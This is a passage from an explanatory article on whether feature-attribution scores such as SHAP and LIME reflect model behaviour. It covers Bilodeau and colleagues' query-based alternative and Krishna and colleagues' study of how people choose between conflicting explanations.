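They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tables and three image collections. For 20 test cases per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the model's output. This gave them the true answers to two questions: whether raising the feature helped more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing on both questions in almost every experiment.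 Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

The results on tabular data are more damaging than those on images, because people use SHAP scores to decide which feature to change. Each image question concerned a slight change to one pixel, which few users would ask about. An attribution that is useless for single pixels can still show which part of a picture the classifier relied on.

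The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then ask the model. The applicant could submit her application again with an income of 45. To find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature within some range, a researcher can try n random values in that range and see whether any of them changes the output enough. This never raises a false alarm about a feature that has no effect there. If the feature can change the output by at least ε somewhere in a range of width δ, and the output never changes faster than a rate L, the paper gives the probability of detecting it as

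1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The formula works because the output can't jump. If it differs at one value, it also differs at nearby values, so a random query can detect the difference without landing on that exact value. With L = 1, a range of 5% and a change of 1%, the bracket is 0.6, and five queries have about a 92% chance of detecting the difference.

The number of queries needed rises steeply when features can act together. For ten pixels that might form a watermark, with the same ranges, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 queries. Their test is deliberately crude, and more efficient ones exist, but it is unclear which questions those are guaranteed to work for. Direct queries are best suited to a specific question about a few features, and they don't help someone who has thousands of features and doesn't yet know which to ask about.

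### What people do with the scores

A faithful score may still not help anyone. To study how people choose between conflicting scores, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, pairs of explanations for the network that rated defendants. In 68% of responses, participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option, and gradient times input only 7.0% of the time.

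The participants' reasons had little to do with the model. About a third concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent the paper was. In another third, participants said one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23% they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

Choosing between explanations by intuition is especially risky because the scores are most useful when the model does something unexpected. For example, a user who preferred the more sensible-looking explanation of the newsgroup classifier would have discarded the one that revealed its fault, a reliance on the word "Posting".

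Fourteen participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five described no way of resolving the disagreement, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fitted the model. The first two groups, 12 people in total, make up the widely quoted 86% who resolve disagreements arbitrarily or don't know how to resolve them.

This study recorded preferences, so it can't show whether the scores made anyone better at predicting the model or finding its errors. The earlier research that Krishna and colleagues review is discouraging. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists did not understand interpretability tools well and could not use them effectively to debug models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. The second result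 is only indirect evidence about attribution, because it concerns models designed to be readable without a separate explanation. But it shows that people can have more information about how a model reaches its predictions and be less able to tell when those predictions are wrong.
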